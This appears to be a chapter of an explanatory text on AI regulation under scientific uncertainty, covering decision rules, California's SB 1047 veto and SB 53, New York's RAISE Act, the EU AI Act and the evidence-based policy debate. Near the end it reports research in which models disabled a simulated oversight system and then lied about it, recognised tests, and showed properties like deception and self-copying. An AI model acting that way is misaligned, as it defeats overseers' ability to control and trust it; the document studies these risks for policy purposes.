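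The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that policymakers must judge how much caution to show towards risks that remain ambiguous. That judgement corresponds to choosing g in the smooth ambiguity model or α in the Hurwicz rule.

Of the rules covered so far, these reports come closest to following the unanimity principle. The contributors jointly assert what they agree on, for example that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, and leave the rest open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same approach, since it aims to summarise points of agreement among researchers. It does make one suggestion to governments, which is to set up systems for the leading developers to report evidence about risks.

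### The evidence dilemma

Both of Bengio's reports describe an *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove "ineffective or unnecessary", as the 2025 report put it, and one that waits may leave society unprepared. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that early measures might be harmful and that governments might entrench them.

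This is the value-of-waiting problem without the numbers. The earlier calculation showed that the answer depends on which policies a government can reverse, so the dilemma is harder in some cases than in others. A temporary reporting rule that proves useless creates some paperwork, but a government can't recall a dangerous model once a company has released it for anyone to download.

Waiting also helps a government only if evidence arrives in the meantime, and Bengio and colleagues explain why it might not. Developers know what safety problems arose during training and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have a reason not to delay a release for more testing, since they can lose customers to less careful rivals.

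Bengio mentions two kinds of early warning system that might ease the dilemma. One kind prescribes safeguards once new evidence of danger appears, like the if-then commitments discussed earlier. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The choice of who has to produce the evidence can decide the outcome, because the two systems have opposite defaults if no useful evidence ever arrives. Under the first, the regulator would leave the technology alone, with an expected loss of 125.5 if it trusts both groups equally. Under the second, it would keep the technology restricted, with a loss of 100.

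### California's veto

California faced the dilemma in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

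Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only large and expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about the others. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any solution to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

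State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied that it lacked an empirical basis. In a California State Senate press release, he accused the governor of claiming both that the bill went too far and that it didn't go far enough. He added that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom's complaint about targeting was an argument against this bill, but it doesn't by itself support doing nothing. Suppose safeguards were so badly targeted that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 900 instead of 500. Safeguards would then never be the regulator's best option. It would be best to leave the technology alone if the probability of catastrophe were below 10%, and to restrict it strictly if the probability were higher. A regulator who accepted the complaint and put the probability at 12.55% would have to move to strict restriction.

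Newsom could have signed the bill and also commissioned the analysis he requested. Waiting makes sense only if a law would be hard to change afterwards. Suppose losses build up over 20 years, a study takes one of those years, and the regulator trusts both groups equally. If safeguards became permanent once adopted, it would be better to wait for the study before adopting them, provided it had more than about an 8% chance of showing which group was right. If the regulator could revise the safeguards later, adopting them at once would always be better. California's position was between these two cases, because legislatures do amend laws, though often slowly.

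The veto most resembles a decision to wait for information. But it isn't clear from the veto message whether Newsom reasoned that way, because a governor who thought a catastrophe very unlikely, or who worried mainly about driving companies out of the state, could have signed the same message.

### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of researchers to do the analysis he wanted. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version on 17 June (Governor of California, 2025, press release). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles for regulating the most capable models.

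After vetoing a bill for lack of empirical analysis, Newsom consulted Bommasani and colleagues, who call their approach "trust but verify". National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists its main elements as evidence-based policy, transparency, reports of adverse events, and thresholds that the state can adapt. Bommasani and colleagues accept historical analysis and simulations as evidence, as well as records of past harm, and they don't advise waiting until harm has happened. According to Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*, they urge the state to intervene early to limit harm that might be irreversible.

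Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It doesn't include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

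SB 53 identifies the models it covers mainly by the size of their training run, although the veto message criticised SB 1047 for targeting size. The objection may have mattered less for SB 53 because it mostly requires disclosure, so covering a harmless model by mistake does little damage. The objection may also never have been decisive.

Two rules fit SB 53 about equally well. It can be seen as accepting a burden to get information, since incident reports might show which experts are right. It also resembles minimax regret, because it is a middle option that neither camp should consider a terrible mistake. Legislators who feared a catastrophe may have voted for it only because nothing stronger could pass, and readers can't tell from the law's text whether they did.

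### New York, the European Union and the White House

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

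Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. The code names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Some experts in Bengio's reports consider that risk implausible. The EU therefore requires companies to investigate a danger without first deciding which experts are right. This resembles Peterson's ecumenical principle, under which a precautionary assessment must consider every expert's view.

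The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so each signatory can decide how much weight to give the most worried experts. Wiener had argued after the veto that voluntary commitments by industry are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

| Text | Main duty or advice | Closest rule (an interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Reports, 2025 and 2026 | None | Unanimity principle, with other questions left open |
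| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Safety plans, ability to shut models down, liability | Minimax regret, or an average that favours safeguards |
| SB 1047 veto message | More analysis before a law | Waiting for information |
| California working group, 2025 | Transparency, reports of adverse events, adaptable thresholds | Paying for information |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Paying for information, or minimax regret |
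| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | The same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Ecumenical principle |
| White House accord, 2026 | Voluntary commitments | None, because each signatory chooses |

None of the laws bans a type of model because one group of experts fears it, although maximin would recommend such a ban in the regulator's example. Legislators may have rejected that reasoning, given the most worried experts little weight, or lacked the votes for a ban.

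### How much evidence should come first

Newsom's demand for empirical analysis is part of a wider campaign for "evidence-based AI policy", whose supporters warn against rules based on speculation. Several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal".

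Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these statements and reply to them. They accept that evidence is indispensable but think that demanding too much before acting makes it harder to gather. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Many researchers have also received money from the companies that regulation would affect. An official who looks only at existing evidence will therefore tend to overlook certain dangers.

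They also argue that the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would happen 39% of the time, compared with 91% if the chance were 1%. Nine successes should therefore have shifted the odds toward the 1% estimate by a factor of only about 2.4.

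Casper and colleagues' most serious charge is that interested parties can manufacture doubt to cause delay. They describe how industries did this in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, by promoting biased science and insisting that the evidence was too weak to justify action. They compare quotations from the tobacco and climate debates with a strikingly similar passage from the Lofgren letter. They also complain that the 2024 article did not list the commercial affiliations of five of its authors.

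The history justifies suspicion, but it doesn't show that the doubts about AI are false. Tobacco companies used an argument that is sometimes correct, and people who campaign for AI regulation have interests too. How much harm manufactured doubt can do depends on the decision rule, and a government that requires scientific consensus before it acts has chosen the rule that is easiest for a company to exploit. Suppose nine experts say 25% and one, paid by the industry, says 0.1%. If the regulator acts only when every expert favours acting, the one dissenter can block any law. If the regulator averages the forecasts, it gets 22.5% and still restricts the technology. Under maximin, the dissenter would have no effect, but a single alarmist could determine the decision alone.

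A high standard of evidence also allows large expected losses, which its supporters seldom mention. If the regulator refuses to restrict the technology until the probability of catastrophe reaches 50%, then just below that point, leaving the technology alone has an expected loss of about 500, compared with 100 for restriction. The standard would minimise expected loss only if the loss from restriction were about 500. Someone who thinks a ban would be nearly impossible to lift, or that the state needs a very strong reason to limit freedom, might accept that figure.

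### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues narrow the dispute by distinguishing *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a rule that packets must show nutrition facts is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

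"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. As of February 2025, by the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these and partly adopted another five. The United Kingdom and the US federal government had each adopted only one, a national AI institute. California's SB 53 later introduced several of the others.

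Compulsory documentation matters because companies have a reason not to write down their concerns. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue the company. If documentation is voluntary, companies that take more care to record risks may therefore create more evidence against themselves.

They call the downside of process rules practically negligible, which is too strong. Suppose a reporting law has a downside of 1 in the regulator's units and a 10% chance of revealing in time which group is right. With equal weights on the groups, the law is worth about 3. Its benefit still exceeds its downside if the concerned group gets 7% of the weight, but not if it gets 5%. Someone certain that the sceptics are right would see no value in it. Process rules therefore appeal to people who are unsure, but they are not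 a no-regret policy for everyone.

The thresholds in these laws can also become outdated. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, instead of during training. A law that counts only training operations could then miss a dangerous system, leaving the evidence uncollected.

The two sides are closer on process rules than their papers suggest. Bommasani and four others who wrote the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised also wrote the California report, which recommends transparency and incident reporting. Bommasani and Casper were both writers for Bengio's 2025 and 2026 reports. The two sides haven't settled how much evidence would justify telling a company not to build or release something.

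### Evidence that may never be good enough

Some dangers may never meet a high standard of evidence, however long a government waits. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties of AI systems that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deceiving people or copying themselves to other computers. Three of the researchers rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. The team concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible".

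They use "plausible" to describe the direction and quality of the evidence and don't attach a probability to it, so a regulator couldn't put "weakly plausible" into the table in place of 0.1% or 25%. Lohn recommends asking experts for a different kind of plausibility, which measures how little evidence there is against an outcome.

No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suggest this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape human control would be dangerous. They conclude that regulators shouldn't apply one standard of evidence to every kind of risk. A government that demanded the same proof for loss of control as for online fraud would in effect rule out ever acting on loss of control.

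Critics could object that this makes the claim impossible to refute, since weak evidence would never count against it. Uuk and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting negative findings. They judged that the evidence weighs slightly against current models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. They also advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with better evidence. Three of the six researchers list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so their moderate verdict goes somewhat against that organisation's interest.

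Uuk and colleagues' finding on situational awareness seems to contradict the 2026 international report, in which Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Uuk and colleagues worry that models do well on questions about themselves because they memorised the answers, whereas Bengio and colleagues cite models whose written reasoning mentions that a task might be a test. Experts can disagree even on an apparently factual question about existing systems because they define the question differently.

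### Whether events in 2026 changed official positions

By February 2026, laboratory evidence had changed how Bengio described the risks. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year. In one experiment described in the new report, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. But Bengio and his colleagues still recommended no policy and described experts as divided over loss of control.

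That report used evidence published before December 2025, so it can't show how officials responded to AI incidents later in 2026. SB 53 and the RAISE Act can't either, because both were signed in 2025. The Singapore consensus of August 2026 recommends that governments get better reporting from developers, much as the California working group did a year earlier. The White House accord followed in September, but its date alone doesn't prove that incidents prompted it. The accord is also voluntary, so it is weak evidence that officials saw the danger as greater than before.

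Governments could make the effect of an incident easier to see by stating in advance what kind of event would lead them to tighten the rules. Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act could then supply the facts. This would work best for moderate, repeated harms. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases of lost control, people might be unable to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it.
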